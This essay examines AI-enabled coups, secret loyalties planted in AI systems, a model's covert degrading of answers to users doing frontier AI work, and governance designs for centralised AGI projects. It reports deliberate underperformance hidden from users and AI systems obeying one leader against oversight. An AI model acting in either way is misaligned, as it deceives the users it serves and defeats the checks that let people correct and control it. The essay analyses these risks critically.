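People who try to take over a country by force normally need many others to obey them. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Within three hours, 190 members had entered the building and voted to cancel the order. The Constitutional Court, which removed Yoon from office the following April, gave part of the credit to protesters and to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders half-heartedly.

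*AI-enabled coups*, a 2025 report by the Forethought researchers Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that advanced AI could remove this protection. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only the leader, and robots ordered to block a parliament would do so without delay. Someone who builds AI systems could also give them a secret loyalty, a hidden disposition to serve one person or group. If AI does most of the work of building its successors, it could pass this loyalty on to them, and eventually to the systems that police forces and armies use. A few people with exclusive access to the strongest systems could also use them to plan a coup, design weapons or break into their opponents' computers. They would not need to control the whole army, because coups have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions that could stop other forces from intervening.

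A plot is also easier to hide when it needs fewer people. If 500 people have to take part, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of exposing it, the chance that it stays secret is less than 1 per cent. If ten people can carry it out with obedient machines, the chance is about 90 per cent.

The number of developers affects the risk of a coup. If five companies had similar AI systems, plotters at one would face four others whose systems could detect or resist them, whereas plotters who controlled the only project would face no such opposition. The report therefore recommends sharing strong capabilities among several independent groups. It also recommends training AI systems to refuse to help with coups and testing them for hidden loyalties.

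A reader of the LessWrong version thought that a human coup would also make it easier for a misaligned AI to take over. The plotters would have to trust their systems to seize power for them, and could not easily use people to keep those systems under control. If so, concentrating power could increase the danger from AI itself, which most supporters of a single project want to reduce.

Spreading the technology carries a similar risk. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, predicted that rival companies' models, and eventually open-weight models, would soon match the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos models. A smaller group could then disrupt a government at a vulnerable moment. Part of that prediction has since come true with GLM-5.3. But governments and companies would usually have something stronger than a small group's copied model, while the leaders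 of a single project might face no stronger opponent.

### A company as rule-maker

A model can work against its user without anyone planning a coup. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, its first generally available Mythos-class model, on 9 June 2026. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes the outcry over page 13 of the system card, the company's report on how it tested the model. When users asked for help with frontier AI development, such as setting up a very large training run or designing AI chips, Fable 5 would give them deliberately weaker answers. Willison (2026) reproduced the original wording, which said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user". Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the methods, which included modifying the user's request and steering the model's internal processing.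 By contrast, users who triggered the safeguards on hacking or biology saw a notice that a less powerful model was answering.

Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic expected the policy to affect about 0.03 per cent of traffic, but the critics objected to the principle. Dean Ball, who had argued for regulating AI companies rather than individual models, wrote that the policy made it more plausible that AI safety was hype to justify monopolies. Howard said that Anthropic would still use its best model for its own frontier research while sabotaging others who tried the same, so the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow. Behnam Neyshabur, who had helped to lead Anthropic's work on an AI scientist, thought that concentrating such capabilities would slow science and harm humanity.

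Anthropic soon gave way. "We made the wrong tradeoff, and we apologize for not getting the balance right," a spokesperson told Goldman. In a longer statement, which Willison also reproduced, Anthropic explained that a visible safeguard takes time to make robust because people can probe it for weaknesses. An invisible one could be narrower and block fewer harmless requests by mistake, which let Anthropic release the model sooner.

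Anthropic ended the secrecy but kept the restriction. In the revised version of 11 June, its *System Card* (2026) says that requests which trigger the safeguard in the company's apps go to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and that the user is told. It justifies the restriction by the risk of speeding up developers whose safeguards may be weaker. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on LessWrong, defends Anthropic's right to keep rivals from using its model to build their own, even if part of the motive is commercial, but calls the secrecy a serious mistake. Willison would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

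A model that secretly gives worse answers to its maker's competitors has a mild form of the secret loyalty described in *AI-enabled coups*. Anthropic's system card lists undermining research at other AI developers as one way a misaligned model could cause harm, so the company had deliberately built in a behaviour it treated elsewhere as a danger. But Anthropic had published the policy, though only on page 13 of 319, and it changed course within two days. Its customers could also have switched to another developer, which would be impossible under a single project.

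Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks the disclosure and the apology missed the real problem, which was that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make. Konwinski grants that advanced AI could help people launch cyberattacks or make biological weapons, and that many laboratory leaders are thoughtful. "But good intentions are not a governance system," he writes. He compares AI with the early internet, which telecommunications and computing companies had strong reasons to close off. Vint Cerf's protocols let different networks communicate, Tim Berners-Lee designed the web so that anyone could build on it, and people built whole industries without asking permission.

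Konwinski admits that his proposed research commons could not match the budgets of the largest companies, but he hopes that limited resources would push it towards new model designs and safety methods that those companies had overlooked. The commons could also restore some of the outside expertise that a merger removes. He believes that safety comes from correcting errors in the open, as in medicine and aviation.

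That argument is strongest for errors that people can correct. Nobody can take back a model that helps to design viruses once it has been released, and Konwinski's essay leaves open what the commons would withhold and who would decide. Whoever controlled access would also be making rules, though they would probably be more accountable if they answered to public funders.

### When concentration may be the lesser danger

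Forethought's best guess is that centralising Western AGI development would be "probably net bad" because it would concentrate power. It is very uncertain, but thinks nobody should be very confident that centralising would be good. It also doubts that centralising would do much to prevent an AI takeover, since it would probably push China to move faster.

Better security is one argument for a single project. A thief who steals a model's weights escapes every check on its developer, and a single project would have fewer systems to protect and more help from the government. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company met the third of the five security levels defined by the research organisation RAND, the level that would probably stop criminal gangs. But a single project would be a more tempting target, and if it grew large enough, it could have more staff and buildings to protect than the companies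 it replaced. The government could also help several companies to protect themselves, though Forethought's researchers say they are not security experts.

If one developer will end up dominant anyway, it would be better to plan for a good monopoly early, but Forethought doubts that one will. If AGI cost each developer $50 billion and earned $120 billion in total, two firms that shared the revenue equally would each make a profit, though three would not. High costs would therefore limit the number of developers, but not necessarily to one.

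A leading developer could still get far ahead by using its AI to improve its AI. To prevent this, governments could make it sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) of its best model. If effective compute grew tenfold a year, rivals would be at most about a year behind.

The strongest objection is that if one careless developer can cause a catastrophe for everyone, each extra developer adds danger, so a single project might be safer even if it gained far too much power. Suppose the chance of someone seizing permanent control is 3 per cent with five projects and 15 per cent with one. The table, which assumes that projects fail independently, shows how bad a seizure of power would have to be, compared with a catastrophe, for merging the five projects into one to do more harm than good.

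| Each project's chance of catastrophe | Total chance with five projects | Total chance with one | Merging does more harm if a seizure of power is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 1% | 0.3 times as bad as a catastrophe |
| 5% | 23% | 5% | 1.5 times as bad |
| 33% | 87% | 33% | 4.5 times as bad |
| 90% | almost 100% | 90% | 0.8 times as bad |

The numbers are invented, but they help to explain why informed people disagree. Someone who thinks each project is fairly safe has good reason to fear a monopoly more than competing projects. Someone who thinks each has a one-in-three chance of killing everyone should probably accept a monopoly, unless permanent dictatorship seems several times worse than extinction. Forethought's researchers put the chance of disaster from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, which places them near the top of the table, though they had not modelled the trade-off.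 If the projects share the same flaws, merging them prevents fewer catastrophes, which weakens the case for a monopoly.

The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet test of August 1949, and it did not use them to take over the world. This precedent is only partly reassuring, because the country had just a few dozen bombs as late as 1948 and needed thousands of people to use them. A president could not have used bombs to govern a country, whereas advanced AI might do the work of officials and police. Oversight of the project that built the bomb was also weak. Only a handful of congressional leaders knew about the project, and Harry Truman learned what it was making only after he succeeded Franklin Roosevelt as president.

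A government could also deal with the careless developer without a merger. Forethought suggests requiring every company to get approval from a central body before training a much more capable model. One strict reviewer would then check every company, and rivals could still watch each other, but the reviewer would hold great power. Forethought thinks the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement probably matters much more than the number of projects.

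### Designs for keeping control without abuse

Forethought asked what would concretely stop a centralised project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had huge power, and had not seen a design that answered this convincingly. Nick Bostrom's *Open global investment as a governance model for AGI* relies on shareholders and property law, while Belfield's proposal relies on a partnership among allied countries. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes the American government already controls such a project and asks how to make it safer, without taking a position on whether it should exist.

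| | Bostrom | Belfield | Hastings-Woodhouse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it | Shareholders around the world, in one company or several | The United States, its allies and private companies | The American government controls it directly |
| Who checks it | The host government, shareholders and courts | Several governments that share decisions and costs | A civilian board of experts with binding powers from Congress |
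| What makes it safe | Mainly the host government's rules | Shared facilities with strong security and less pressure to hurry | Proof of safety at each stage, and staff who can halt the work |

Bostrom wants people and governments everywhere to be able to buy shares in the companies that develop AGI, which would give rival countries a peaceful way to gain some profit and influence. He argues that this would be fairer than an American state project, because the United States has only 4.2 per cent of the world's people. Both would still be extremely unequal. On the Gini index, where 0 means everyone has an equal share and 1 means one person has everything, he puts the American project at about 0.96 and worldwide share ownership at perhaps 0.90 to 0.92.

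Wide ownership does not guarantee wide control. Bostrom's illustration includes ordinary shares with one vote each and special shares with 1,000. If founders held 1 per cent of the shares, all special, and everyone else held ordinary ones, the founders would have 91 per cent of the votes. Bostrom says votes should ideally be spread widely too, but his design allows this outcome.

Bostrom's main answer to Forethought's question is that property law is older and sturdier than any new institution. If the American government seized the company, foreign governments could, as a last resort, seize the data centres on their territory. He also imagines chips that several parties could jointly disable remotely. These measures mostly protect the company from governments, and some of the same legal defences could help it resist legitimate control. The version with several companies addresses the question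 better, because rivals would remain. In his example of a single company, governments might hinder its competitors and waive competition law so that it could buy them, which would remove the critics that Forethought wants to keep. Bostrom does not favour either version.

Belfield's partnership would pool money from the United States, allied democracies and the leading chip and AI companies. Belfield ranked private, national and allied projects on seven qualities. The allied project came first on five, including safety and resistance to misuse, second on security and last on feasibility. These rankings are one researcher's judgements, and he did not claim to settle the debate.

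The partnership's best protection is that its members need each other. The main maker of advanced chipmaking machines is Dutch and the main maker of the chips is Taiwanese, so either country could withhold supplies if Washington ignored the agreement. That threat weakens once the project has enough chips. Belfield also doubts that allies who depend on American military protection could credibly set up a rival project.

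He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter programme, which shows how unequal such arrangements can be. The United States expelled Turkey from the programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air defence system, although Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and Turkish factories made parts for it. The proposed partnership would eventually absorb the remaining Western projects, leaving few outsiders able to judge its work.

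Hastings-Woodhouse gives the most detailed safety rules. Before training a large model, and again before using it internally or giving it more access, technical staff would have to make a case that it was safe. The project could proceed only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Any worker could trigger a halt, as any sailor can on an aircraft carrier's deck, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Staff could raise objections through a representative who kept their names secret, and separate teams would audit the project and estimate its risks.

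Congress would give the board its powers, but the President might choose its members, as with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, one of the board's models. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed a member of that commission, Christopher Hanson, who said the dismissal was illegal and without cause. A president who could do the same to the AGI board could replace members who voted no. Hastings-Woodhouse would limit the board to judging technical safety, partly to keep it from gaining too much power. The paper treats the wider danger of power concentration as outside its scope. The rules therefore protect better against an accident than against a leader who wants to misuse the project.

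The workers' right to halt the project might be harder to take away, because it does not depend on a few appointments. But it protects the public only while people do the work. If most of the staff were replaced by AI systems that obeyed the project's leaders, few people would be left to call a halt.
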